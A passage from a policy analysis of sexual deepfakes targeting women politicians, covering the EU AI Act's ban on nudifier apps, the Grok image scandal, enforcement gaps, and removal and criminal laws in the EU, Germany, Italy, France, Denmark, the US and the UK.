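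The matching figures of one in six women for Congress and the European Parliament are probably a coincidence. The American researchers searched a short list of deepfake sites, and much of the material was evidently still online, since it came down after their warning. Several of the largest public deepfake collections closed between the two searches, and most of the exposed MEPs were counted because of gateway pages or leftover records. The American figure is probably closer to the share of women who had actually appeared in deepfakes.

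### Other counts

Shultz said the September audit was, to his knowledge, the first to cover all 27 member states. He and the groups he works with produced all four audits, which cover Congress, the eight democracies, the national parliaments and the European Parliament. The audits use much the same method, searching for names on a chosen list of sites, so any weakness in it is likely to affect all of them. Their agreement about gender is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent teams would be.

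Other kinds of research do support them on that point. Stephan collected 100 documented cases of fake intimate images of public officials in 14 countries, and only three involved men. The women ranged from presidential candidates to local city commissioners, which again suggests that a politician does not need to be nationally famous to be targeted. At least 42 cases occurred at critical political moments, such as a campaign or the weeks before an election. Stephan relied on English-language reports and warned against generalising from them. Journalists pay more attention to candidates during campaigns, so they may be more likely to report a fake then.

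Asking politicians directly gives much higher figures. Stephan cites a 2016 survey of 55 women parliamentarians from 39 countries, in which 42 per cent had seen extremely humiliating or sexually charged images of themselves on social media. Some were doctored nudes, made years before apps let anyone produce them. The sample was small and the question covered more than fakes, but the survey could capture images on social networks, which the audits of national parliaments and MEPs did not search.

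## The case for banning the tools

Supporters of a ban on nudifiers believe that the harm begins when someone makes a fake, whether or not anyone posts it. They want authorities to search for the tools instead of waiting for a victim to complain. Supporters include Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president; the MEPs who signed the letters of 30 September and 25 November; and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who negotiated the ban as one of the Parliament's rapporteurs, the members who take charge of a bill.

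McNamara's argument is largely about control. In Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, he described people whose lives are "turned upside down by a few clicks" after someone puts a photograph from a family gathering through an app, and who then know that the result may stay "out of their control forever". A removal order can't restore that control, because it comes only after the woman has found the picture, and others may have copied it by then. Shultz and colleagues likewise object that the EU's existing rules take effect only after the harm and depend on victims to find and report the images.

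Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, made a similar point on the day the ban began to apply. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, she said it was "not nearly enough" to remove content after the harm or to be transparent about it. By transparency she probably meant labels. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explained that since the same day, providers of generative AI systems already on the EU market before August have had to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form. A label may stop people from believing a picture is real, but it does little for a woman whose colleagues have already seen it.

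A ban is harder to justify when the fake stays on one man's phone and the woman never learns of it. EU lawmakers described such material as sexual violence in itself, and as a risk to the victim's dignity, autonomy and private life. Someone who doubts that a fake can harm a woman who doesn't know about it can still support the ban, because any private fake can become public after a quarrel, a blackmail attempt or the theft of a phone.

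Supporters also argue that it is more practical for authorities to start with suppliers, because huge numbers of people use nudifiers and far fewer supply them. They add that a dedicated nudifier, unlike an image editor or a social network, has few lawful uses that anyone would miss.

### How Grok led to the ban

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not cover nudifiers. Most of the package concerned other matters. It postponed duties for high-risk AI systems and reduced paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

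The politics changed at the end of December 2025, when X made it very easy to have Grok edit pictures on the platform and users began asking it to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, from 29 December to 8 January. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made on X, used an AI tool to help sort them, found that about 65 per cent were sexualised, and applied that share to the total. By the same method, they estimated that about 23,000 images appeared to show children.

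With a sample that large, chance would move the total by only about 30,000 images either way. The definition matters much more, because the group counted realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It also did not examine the prompts or the original photographs. The three million may therefore include images of people who had agreed, people who do not exist and people who were already wearing a bikini. The figure is good evidence that Grok produced sexualised pictures on an enormous scale, but it does not show how many were sexual deepfakes.

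X blamed its users for the prompts they wrote, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. The lawmakers rejected that defence, and the ban makes companies responsible for foreseeable misuse of the generators they offer.

Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor, pointed out in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes* that the EU could already order a platform such as X to change the Grok feature or switch it off. But the EU's strongest powers of this kind apply to very large platforms, and most nudifiers are separate, much smaller sites. McNamara told Heinz that people saw a "lacuna in the law" and that the Omnibus offered an opportunity to fill it. That bill, which amended the AI Act, was already going through the Parliament and the Council, and both added a ban to it.

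Their negotiators agreed on 7 May. The Parliament approved the text during its session of 15 to 18 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The EU published the law on 24 July, it entered into force three days later, and the ban has applied since 2 December. Publication came less than seven months after the scandal, which is very quick by the EU's standards, probably because it did not have to start a new bill.

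### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that the EU bans outright, such as using AI with subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm (Future of Life Institute, *Chapter II*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to the list. Point (ba) covers intimate material of people who have not consented, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant.

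The table sets out the elements of point (ba), using the explanations in the law's recitals and the definitions elsewhere in the AI Act.

| Element | What it covers | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | Making a system available in the EU for the first time, for money or free | Developing the technical ability without releasing it |
| Putting into service | Supplying a system to someone for first use, or starting to use one's own | The same |
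| Use | Using any AI system for the purpose of making such material | Accidental results, and lawful uses of a badly protected system |
| Realistic images, video, audio or similar material | A credible, lifelike face, voice or body, even in an absurd setting | Cartoons and physically impossible bodies |
| Identifiable natural person | A real person whom others could recognise | Invented people |
| Intimate parts or sexually explicit activity | Genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae, or any sexually explicit act | Partly nude pictures that show none of these |
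| No consent | Anything short of the person's free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit agreement to that material | Material to which the person has agreed in this way |

*Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (Batista Cabanas, 2026) describes how a nudifier analyses the outline of a clothed person and puts a synthetic naked body in its place. The body in the picture is therefore not the woman's own. The lawmakers anticipated this, and a fake counts as realistic even if it does not match her real appearance.

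Many of the pictures that caused the outrage in January showed women in bikinis, but the ban covers a fake bikini picture only if it reveals one of the listed intimate parts or shows a sexual act. A company could therefore comply and still let users make fake pictures of a colleague or a politician in underwear. Lawmakers had a reason for this limit, since a broader rule might have covered shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually. Other laws may still protect the women in such pictures.

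Consent has to come from the person in the picture, so it is not enough for a user to tick a box saying that person agreed. Under the recitals, anyone who offers a system intended for such material needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A service that undresses only adults who have verifiably agreed could therefore remain legal. The lawmakers also allowed for medical imaging, including emergencies in which a patient cannot consent.

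Changing the background of existing intimate material, adding a caption or improving the contrast does not count as manipulation, provided the edit does not expose more of the body or change the nature of the sexual activity. Someone who uses AI to sharpen a stolen nude photograph does not violate this ban, although sharing the photograph may well be a crime.

Read literally, that exception could also cover face-swapping, one of the oldest kinds of sexual deepfake. A face-swap tool replaces the face of a performer in a pornographic video with another woman's, without exposing more of the body or changing the sexual activity. The better reading is that the tool generates new material of the woman whose face it adds, because the original video did not show her. The Commission could usefully confirm this in its guidelines.

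### When a general image generator breaks the law

Most image generators are not nudifiers, but many can produce nudes. A provider breaks the law if its product is intended to make the forbidden material. For any other product, the provider breaks the law only if the forbidden output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

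For a general image generator, the rule works more like a duty of care than a ban. The recitals list possible safeguards: removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and results, detecting abuse and letting people report it. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report.

Critics who call the wording vague have a point about how good the safeguards must be. Under the article, they must "reliably prevent" the output, but under the recital they need only match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude pictures of people, but that users can get around the blocks. That might put both companies in breach of the article's stricter wording, though they would probably meet the recital's as long as they fixed known weaknesses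 promptly.

The Grok case in January looks much easier. Users repeatedly obtained sexualised pictures of real people with simple requests, so the result was plainly foreseeable and reproducible. Under the new rules, X would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate, at least for pictures that revealed intimate parts.

### The size of the fines

The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For large companies the higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes 500 million euros. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower figure, a detail press reports usually omit, as Jarovsky points out.

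This matters a great deal for nudifiers, which are mostly small businesses. A hypothetical site with a turnover of 4 million euros would risk a fine of at most 280,000 euros, less than a hundredth of the headline figure. Its operator might treat that as a cost of doing business. An order to withdraw the product from the EU market would hurt more, if an authority could enforce it.

### Who has to enforce it

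National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, will handle most nudifiers, including small ones that run on another company's model. The Commission's AI Office coordinates these authorities and has exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems embedded in very large platforms or search engines, with some exceptions. Grok on X falls to the AI Office on both grounds. If national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system it supervises, it has four months to tell them whether it will.

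Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. In late November 2026, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had none, according to a press release from the Austrian Greens (Grüne, 2026). Austria still had none on 2 December, APA-OTS reported. Elsewhere the authorities are new. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur took on the role in the summer and has received more than 40 new posts for its AI tasks, Köver writes. Ireland's AI Office, which matters because Google and Meta have their European headquarters there, was only five months old when the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

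Victims in the countries without an authority can still enforce the ban directly in court, according to the European Commission, and they can complain to the AI Office about systems within its remit. But suing requires money and a defendant the victim can find, and nudifier operators tend to be hard to identify.

### What the two letters demanded

The 119 MEPs who signed the letter of 30 September had the support of the leaders of the Social Democrats, the liberals and the Left. They wanted the Commission and the member states to enforce the ban from its first day, and every country to have an authority that would police it and help victims. Lena Schilling argued that a ban protects nobody unless it is enforced from the first day, APA-OTS reported. The signatories also called for firmer use of the DSA against platforms and search engines, faster progress in open cases, and quick adoption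 of the directive on violence against women into national law.

By 25 November the demands had become more specific. The 81 MEPs who signed the second letter asked the Commission to open investigations from 2 December and to check for itself whether companies were still offering or advertising nudifiers. They wanted it to extend its existing DSA proceedings against Meta to cover advertisements for these apps, and to open a new case over Meta's treatment of gender-based violence. They also called for infringement proceedings, in which the Commission can take a member state to court, against countries without an authority. Finally, they wanted permanent funding in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 for enforcement and for services such as victims' hotlines.

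The second letter had fewer signatories, from a narrower range of parties. They came from the Greens, the Left, the liberals and the Social Democrats, whereas German Christian Democrats had signed the first letter. The second letter called for new spending and legal action against governments, which may have put some members off, although nobody has published an explanation.

The argument for authorities acting without waiting for complaints is that a woman usually doesn't know when someone has put her picture through a nudifier, and she cannot name the site. An authority that relied on complaints would therefore hear about only a small and unrepresentative part of the problem. The sites themselves, though, are public and advertise what they do.

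On 2 December the Commission partly met the MEPs' demands. It asked Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudifiers, opened a complaint tool and published draft guidelines on the ban, but it did not announce an investigation of any nudifier site. Virkkunen said the Commission would "not hesitate" to hold providers to account if they were not doing enough.

### The check of ten sites

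That same morning, Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, checked whether the ten most-visited nudifier sites could be accessed from Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine were still accessible. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total of more than 38 million. These figures are estimates from the web traffic company Similarweb, and they count visits, not people or images.

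The researchers also tested the ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a woman or man, to avoid using a real person's photograph. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six delivered a nude for free. The Greens' press release on the same analysis gives the last number as five. Nine of the ten sites mentioned consent only in their terms of use, mostly with a box to tick, according to APA-OTS.

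The test has an unavoidable weakness. The ban protects identifiable people, but the test picture did not show a real person, so a site broke no rule merely by undressing it. In theory, a site could recognise photographs of real people and ask for proof of consent only for those. Nothing suggests that any site does this, but the test cannot rule it out. Mantzarlis sensibly concludes that regulators need either to see how the sites process uploaded pictures or to have a legally protected way of testing them with real photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

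Accounts of who was behind the check differ. NewsIreland.EU reported that Green MEPs had commissioned the research, the Greens attributed it to Agora and Indicator, and Mantzarlis presented it as Indicator's own analysis. Shultz has a stake in the result because Agora campaigns for stricter rules. But an authority could easily verify the main finding, that nine sites were still online.

A check on the first day of the ban showed that most of the big operators were still in the market, four months after the law entered into force. This does not establish that the ban has failed, because no authority could have fined anyone under it before that day. Only one site appeared to have gone, and it operated under Estonian law, NewsIreland.EU reported. Operators within easy reach of EU authorities may take the ban more seriously, but a single site is thin evidence and the reason it disappeared is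 unknown.

### Operators abroad and pages that only link

The ban applies to companies outside the EU if they offer their systems inside it, but it is harder to enforce against them. An operator with a post-office box on another continent can ignore a letter from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, and the authorities may be unable to collect a fine.

Authorities have a stronger option under the EU's general rules on market surveillance. They can have access to a website restricted if it poses a serious risk and no other measure works. Users can get around such blocks, and an operator can move to a new address within hours. But the site loses some visitors, its search ranking and perhaps its payment account with each move. The ban's value against offshore nudifiers may depend less on fines than on whether it gives authorities and businesses a clear legal reason to cut them off.

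The EU ban largely does not cover gateway sites, because a page that only links to a nudifier does not itself supply an AI system, put one into service or use one. A lawyer could argue that a page promoting an illegal service is itself illegal content under the DSA, but that is a separate law with different duties. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the ban to gateway sites, which implies that they think it does not cover those sites now.

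Even a perfectly enforced ban would therefore barely change the study's headline measure of exposure at first. It would not remove the gateway pages or leftover search results behind most of the count, or take down the fake images of the eight women. It would still have real benefits, because it would make many of the links useless and new fakes harder to obtain.

### Open models and private users

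Mantzarlis found that at least two of the ten sites sent users' photographs to what they labelled as an open-weight model from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If an authority closes a site that uses one, somebody else can still use the model to build another site, or run it on a home computer, where no authority can block it.

Lawmakers had to decide how far the original developer of a model should be liable when others misuse it. In April, AlgorithmWatch welcomed the planned ban but wanted it drafted so that it would not affect legitimate uses (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Addition to the AI Act*). The group also warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others, which it feared would stifle research and strengthen the largest companies. The final text partly addresses that concern.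 According to Köver, a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system.

It is less certain whether the ban covers someone who shares only a modified model or a small add-on file. The ban applies to AI systems, and a file of model weights is not a complete system until someone combines it with software. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary for a Swedish digital rights site, does not fully resolve this. He writes that distributing weights is not obviously covered in the same way as offering a finished system, but also that sharing an add-on made for undressing people is illegal. It is clearer, as he notes, that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned practices. The uncertainty matters because people already share thousands of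 such files, including the models of particular women described earlier. Shultz and colleagues ask for the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, and clear rules for add-on files would be a good place to start.

The argument for the ban and its text differ most on private use. Point (ba) forbids "the use" of a system to make the material, and the Commission announced that such systems cannot be used in the EU. Alexandersson concludes that a person who makes a fake nude on a home computer breaks the law directly. McNamara also said that those "deliberately using AI to create these images" must not be allowed to do so.

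The ban on use applies only where a "deployer" uses the system for the forbidden purpose. The general provisions of the AI Act, in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*, exclude people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity from the definition of a deployer. On that reading, the ban would apply to someone who makes fakes on commission, but not to a man who makes a fake nude from a colleague's photograph for his own use. The company that supplied the tool would be liable in both cases.

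The Commission can address the question in its guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. But guidelines do not bind the courts, and a definition that applies to the whole Act would be hard to explain away. For now, private users are mainly subject to national criminal law. Alexandersson mentions defamation and unlawful breach of privacy as possible offences in Sweden. The EU directive on violence against women requires states to punish sharing, so someone who makes a fake but does not share it may break no EU rule, even though the ban's supporters believe the harm has already begun.

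## The case for punishing offenders and removing images within 48 hours

On this view, making or sharing a sexual deepfake is an offence against the person depicted, so the law should make it a crime, give that person rights against whoever made or spread it, and get the image offline quickly. Many governments hold some version of this view. The German cabinet adopted a bill against digital violence on 7 October 2026, two days after Agora presented its study, and lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have given platforms 48 hours to remove a reported image.

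The German bill rests largely on the idea of sexual self-determination. *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden* (Köver, 2026) reports that the government, in explaining a related offence of covert filming, described this right as the freedom to decide who has access to one's intimate body parts and how. Applying the idea to deepfakes requires a further argument, because a nudifier generates a fake body and reveals nothing about the real one. Supporters can answer that the picture still puts a recognisable woman into a sexual scene she did not choose. Her colleagues may believe the picture is real, and even those who don't have seen her depicted that way.

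Criminal law can also punish people who make pornographic deepfakes at home for their own use, whom the nudifier ban probably doesn't cover. But it can do so only where lawmakers have criminalized making deepfakes as well as sharing them, and most have not.

### What the EU directive requires

Directive (EU) 2024/1385 sets a minimum for the member states, which have until 14 June 2027 to write it into national law. In the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), the offence has the name "non-consensual sharing of intimate or manipulated material", and the word "sharing" is accurate. Under Article 5, a deepfake is a crime if all of these conditions apply:

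- Someone produces or alters the material and subsequently makes it accessible to the public through information technology.
- The material makes it appear that a person is engaged in sexually explicit activities.
- That person has not consented.
- The conduct is likely to cause that person serious harm.

Making a fake and keeping it is not an offence under the directive. Sending one to a single colleague probably isn't either, because the sender has not made it accessible to the public. Threatening to publish a fake in order to coerce someone is an offence, even if the picture is never published.

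The condition about sexual activity creates a less obvious gap. Nudifiers typically produce a picture of a woman who is naked but not engaged in sexual activity. Article 5 has another provision for images of "the intimate parts of a person", but a court would have to accept that a synthetic body counts as hers. The new ban in the AI Act is clearer, since it lists the intimate parts and applies even if the fake does not match the woman's real appearance. Governments that copy the directive word for word could have a criminal law that fits nudifiers less well than the rules for the companies that supply them.

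Under the directive, the maximum sentence for the offence must be at least one year in prison. One circumstance that may justify a harsher sentence is that the offender chose the victim because she was a public representative. States must also ensure that the material is removed promptly, and their authorities must be able to order hosts to remove it. These are minimum rules, so a state can also punish the making of a fake, cover simple nudes or set longer sentences.

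### Italy, France and Germany

The Plataforma Portuguesa para os Direitos das Mulheres (2026), a Portuguese women's rights organisation, describes national laws as fragmented, with specific offences in some countries and only general privacy or defamation law in others. It lists Germany among the countries with specific offences. Germany does have such offences for some real photographs, but Schmidt (2025) concluded in *Expertise zur Kriminalisierung nicht einvernehmlicher sexualisierender Deepfakes*, a legal opinion for the victims' organisation HateAid, that the two main German provisions on intimate images do not apply to sexual deepfakes of adults.

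Shultz and colleagues list Italy and France among the countries that already have specific laws. Italy's offence, in force since October 2025, covers all harmful AI fakes. France created a separate offence for sexual AI fakes in May 2024.

| | Is making a fake punished? | Must the victim complain? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | No, only spreading it | Usually | One to five years in prison |
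| France | No, only showing it to the public or to another person | No | Up to two years and a fine of 60,000 euros; up to three years and 75,000 euros if published online |
| Germany (bill) | Yes | Usually, under the current section on intimate images, which the bill would rewrite | A fine or up to two years in prison |

Italy has the longest prison sentences of the three, but its offence is the hardest to prove. Prosecutors must show that the fake caused unjust harm and could deceive people about whether it is genuine. A defendant could argue that a picture on a site openly devoted to fakes deceives nobody. The French offence has no such condition for sexual material, so labelling a picture "fake" is no defence. France also punishes showing the picture to just one other person, which the directive probably does not require.

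Requiring a complaint gives the victim some control over whether there is a trial, which can bring new attention to a picture she would rather people forgot. It also means nothing happens until she finds out about the picture. Italian prosecutors can act without a complaint in some cases, including when the offence is against a public authority because of its functions. But an individual MEP may not count as a public authority, and a man who collects fake nudes of famous women may not be acting because of the MEP's functions.

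The German bill is the only one of the three that would punish making a fake that nobody else sees. *Bundesrat will strengere Regeln für Smart Glasses* (Köver, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, backed the plan on 20 November but asked for a maximum sentence of five years instead of two. The chamber argued that two years did not reflect how widely such images spread or how badly they violate a person's rights. The same maximum would apply to real and fake images, so prosecutors would not have to prove how someone made a picture.

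### Denmark's right over one's own likeness

Denmark's government proposed a different approach in 2025, using copyright law to give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice from 2026. Nobody could share such an imitation publicly without the person's consent, with exceptions for satire, parody and similar uses. The right would last until 50 years after the person's death.

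This works through private claims. The person shown can demand removal and seek compensation without having to show that the imitation is sexual or that anyone meant to cause harm. That could make a removal request much simpler. A moderator needs to know whether the picture is a realistic imitation of the woman and whether she agreed to it, but usually doesn't have to decide whether it meets the definition of a sexual offence.

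A private right is only as useful as the claimant's ability to enforce it. She needs a defendant she can identify and locate, or at least a platform that responds. The right also doesn't cover fakes that someone makes but doesn't share. It would complement a criminal offence rather than replace one.

### Removing one image under EU law

Suppose a fake nude of an MEP appears on a small forum and another user copies it to a large social network. In the EU, once she finds both pictures, she can send each site a notice under Article 16 of the DSA with the picture's exact address, an explanation of why it is illegal, her contact details and a statement that she is acting in good faith. The site must deal with the notice in a timely and diligent way and tell her its decision without undue delay. If it knows the picture is illegal and leaves it up, it can become liable itself.

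The DSA sets no deadline in hours or days. In HateAid's experience, "without undue delay" has meant anything from 30 minutes to 14 days, according to its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung des zivilrechtlichen und strafrechtlichen Schutzes* (2026). HateAid has supported victims in more than 150 court cases, so it knows the system well, though it probably sees a larger share of the difficult cases than of the easy ones.

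The MEP's second option is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people demand the erasure of personal data that someone has used unlawfully. Whoever controls the data normally has a month to respond. Shultz and his co-authors think the law is clear, because nobody has a lawful basis for processing a woman's data to make a sexual deepfake. But they object that, in practice, a victim has to request erasure one web address at a time, and other women on the same site have to make their own requests. If the forum user in the example posts the picture on 20 more pages, the MEP has to find and report each one.

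Shultz and colleagues argue that gateway sites also break the GDPR when they combine a politician's biography, photographs and social media links. The ban on nudifiers largely does not cover such pages, and a rule about intimate images does not help when the only picture is an official portrait. Data protection law may therefore be the most direct remedy available to the 22 MEPs on gateway pages. The GDPR requires many operators outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, but the researchers find that authorities can rarely enforce this.

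If a site refuses, the MEP can complain to a regulator or sue. HateAid estimates that in Germany a claimant risks about 2,800 euros in court and legal fees over a single post, usually has to pay in advance, and may wait months or years for a judgment. Identifying the person behind an anonymous account used to cost about 900 euros more per post. But one advantage of a civil case over a prosecution is that when an account holder blames an unnamed flatmate or colleague for a post, the court can make him support that claim with facts.

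The German bill would remove some of these obstacles. The October version added a right to have platforms delete illegal content, which was missing from the draft HateAid reviewed in May. That draft already let courts block accounts and order platforms to preserve evidence before deleting it.

### Forty-eight hours in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images, real or realistically faked, without consent, or to threaten to do so. The criminal ban took effect immediately. The act also requires platforms to remove the images, and that requirement took effect on 19 May 2026.

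Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the removal duty covers websites, apps and other services that provide a forum for user content. As written, the duty applies to both the small forum and the social network in the example. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and its duplicates.

The request is much like a notice under the DSA. Playboy's form, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, calls for a signature, enough information to find the content, a short statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The victim still has to find the picture and fill in the form, but she gets a fixed deadline for its removal and does not have to look for every copy on the same platform. Someone else can still post the picture elsewhere.

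The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. On the day it took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignored a valid request or had no way to submit one. Platforms can face civil penalties of up to 53,088 dollars per violation, so ignoring 100 valid requests could lead to penalties of up to about 5.3 million dollars if each counted as a violation. The victim cannot sue the platform under the Act, so if it misses the 48-hour deadline, her main step is to complain to the FTC (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

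The FTC's enforcement so far has consisted mainly of letters. It reminded major platforms of their duties on 11 May, according to the National Law Review. It later warned 12 companies offering nudifiers that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving people no way to request the removal of images on their platforms, according to its announcement. According to the FTC's template, these letters are not formal findings of a violation. No lawsuit or fine under the removal duty appears to have followed by early December.

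The letters to the nudifier companies also show the limits of a removal duty. The FTC objected that the companies had no process for requesting removal, since the Act does not ban the tool itself. A company could add that process and continue making fake nudes. If it delivers each image only to the customer who ordered it, the woman depicted may find nothing on its site to report.

### The British deadline and the offences beside it

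The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, combines a deadline with a wider set of crimes. Services on which users share content will have to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The UK government wants platforms to treat such images as seriously as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The new law amends the Online Safety Act, under which Ofcom, the communications regulator, can already fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

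Victims may not be able to rely on the deadline yet. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* carries a notice that some provisions are "prospective", which usually means they are not yet in force, and Osborne Clarke described the duty in the future tense. Shultz and colleagues write that the British rules "now require" removal within 48 hours, which may be slightly premature.

| | EU | United States | United Kingdom |
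|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after a report | None fixed | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Enforced by | National regulators, and the Commission for very large services | FTC | Ofcom |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | In force since 19 May 2026 | Law since 29 April 2026, but possibly not yet in force |

The criminal law on making fakes is further along. According to *Non-consensual intimate images*, by the law firm JMW, it is now an offence to create an intimate fake of another adult without consent, to ask someone else to create one, or to share or threaten to share one. JMW dates the creation offence to January 2026, but International Business Times UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* gives its start date as 6 February. The later date is more likely to be the correct one for prosecutions, since ministers announced in January that the offence was about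 to start.

Making it an offence to request a fake, as well as to share one, is useful. One category in the audit of MEPs covered forum posts asking for fakes of a particular politician. The EU directive's offence of sharing doesn't cover such a post, because the person asking has published no image. In Britain the request could be a crime even if nobody answered it.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act bans nudification tools as well as punishing the people who make and share the pictures. It creates offences of making or distributing the tools, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Individuals as well as companies can commit the offences concerning image generators, and people can be personally liable if they fail to comply with the removal rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026).

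Some people who represent victims think 48 hours is too long. Hanna Basha, a lawyer who acted in a well-known British case over an intimate video, asked why the limit was not 24 hours or even 12. She also pointed out that many victims cannot find where to report the content. A shorter deadline would not help them, because the 48 hours begin only when a report arrives.

A 48-hour deadline would probably help most with large platforms that now take days to respond. In the slowest cases HateAid describes, it would cut the wait by 12 days. It would make no difference where a platform already acts in half an hour, or where an operator ignores every message. Free-speech groups worry that platforms rushing to meet the deadline will take down lawful content.

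### The objection that this comes too late

Shultz and colleagues call legal bans on sexual deepfakes "important but ineffective". They accept that a ban shows how seriously society takes the harm. Their objection to remedies that come after the harm and rely on victims' reports also applies to bans. They add that offenders are often hard to identify and that site operators are often anonymous or abroad. Meanwhile, the tools and sites keep operating. They want governments to judge success by how much abuse they prevent rather than by how many images platforms take down.

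When the study searched 200 sites, eight of the 50 MEPs had a fake sexual image online. For the other 42, there would have been nothing to remove from those sites under a 48-hour rule for intimate images. Most of the sites are small and many are outside the EU, where a deadline is hardest to enforce.

But the study is a poor test of removal deadlines in general. The researchers searched the kind of site where a deadline should work worst and left out the big social networks, where it should work best because the companies have staff, known addresses and a lot of money to lose. A deadline could help a woman considerably when a deepfake of her spreads through a large platform, as many did during the Grok scandal in January, though it would do almost nothing for the women in the audit.

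Anonymity is a more serious problem for prosecutors. To find the person behind an account, they usually need the internet address from which someone uploaded the picture or logged in. German providers keep these records for zero to seven days, according to federal police figures that HateAid cites. An MEP who finds a fake two weeks after its upload may be too late. The German draft partly addresses this by letting courts demand the address of the latest login, which may be more recent than the upload.

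The Deutscher Juristinnenbund (2026), an association of German women lawyers, similarly argued that the April draft relied entirely on identifying individual offenders, when victims also need quick and simple protection against further spread. The right to deletion in the October version partly meets this demand. A victim can use it against a platform without knowing who posted the picture, provided that the platform is within reach of a German court.

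### What criminal law can still do

Defenders of criminal penalties can accept much of Agora's criticism. Almost all criminal laws, including those against burglary and assault, apply after the harm is done, and people do not usually consider them useless. Making an act a crime shows potential offenders where the limit is and gives them a reason not to cross it. It also makes it harder for a school, an employer or a police officer to dismiss a fake nude as a joke.

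Criminal penalties are most likely to deter an offender the victim knows, such as a former partner, a classmate or a colleague. She may suspect who did it, and he has a job and a reputation to lose. Penalties are less likely to deter a stranger who collects fakes of famous women under a false name, and politicians probably attract more of these strangers than most people do. The case for criminal penalties may therefore be stronger for the general population than for MEPs, even though statistics about MEPs have dominated the debate.

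Longer prison sentences are unlikely to deter many more offenders, because research on crime generally finds that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence. The Bundesrat's proposal to raise the German maximum from two years to five may fairly reflect how serious the offence is, but money for investigators would probably deter more people.

The most practical argument for criminalising the creation of sexual deepfakes, and not just their sharing, is that police need a suspected crime before they can investigate. The Bundesrat (2026) documented this problem for covert photographs in places such as public saunas and changing rooms. Because taking them was not an offence, police could not investigate or confiscate the phones. Similarly, if only sharing deepfakes is a crime, a woman who discovers fakes of herself on a colleague's phone may have nothing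 to report, and police may have no grounds to search it for other victims. Making creation an offence solves that problem, but it also gives the state a reason to search private devices for pictures that nobody has shared.

Criminal investigations can also target whole sites. New York prosecutors seized eight domains shortly before the September audit, without each woman having to send a separate request. Agora therefore overstates the contrast between punishing individuals and acting against the infrastructure, at least where prosecutors are willing to pursue a site and have jurisdiction over it.

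### Prosecutions so far

Few figures exist, mainly because the laws are so new. In the United States, a judge passed the first sentence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 8 September 2026, almost 16 months after its criminal provisions took effect. Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a man in Ohio received 15 years in prison. He had harassed several women and sent messages that included AI-made sexual images of one of them. Investigators found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images.

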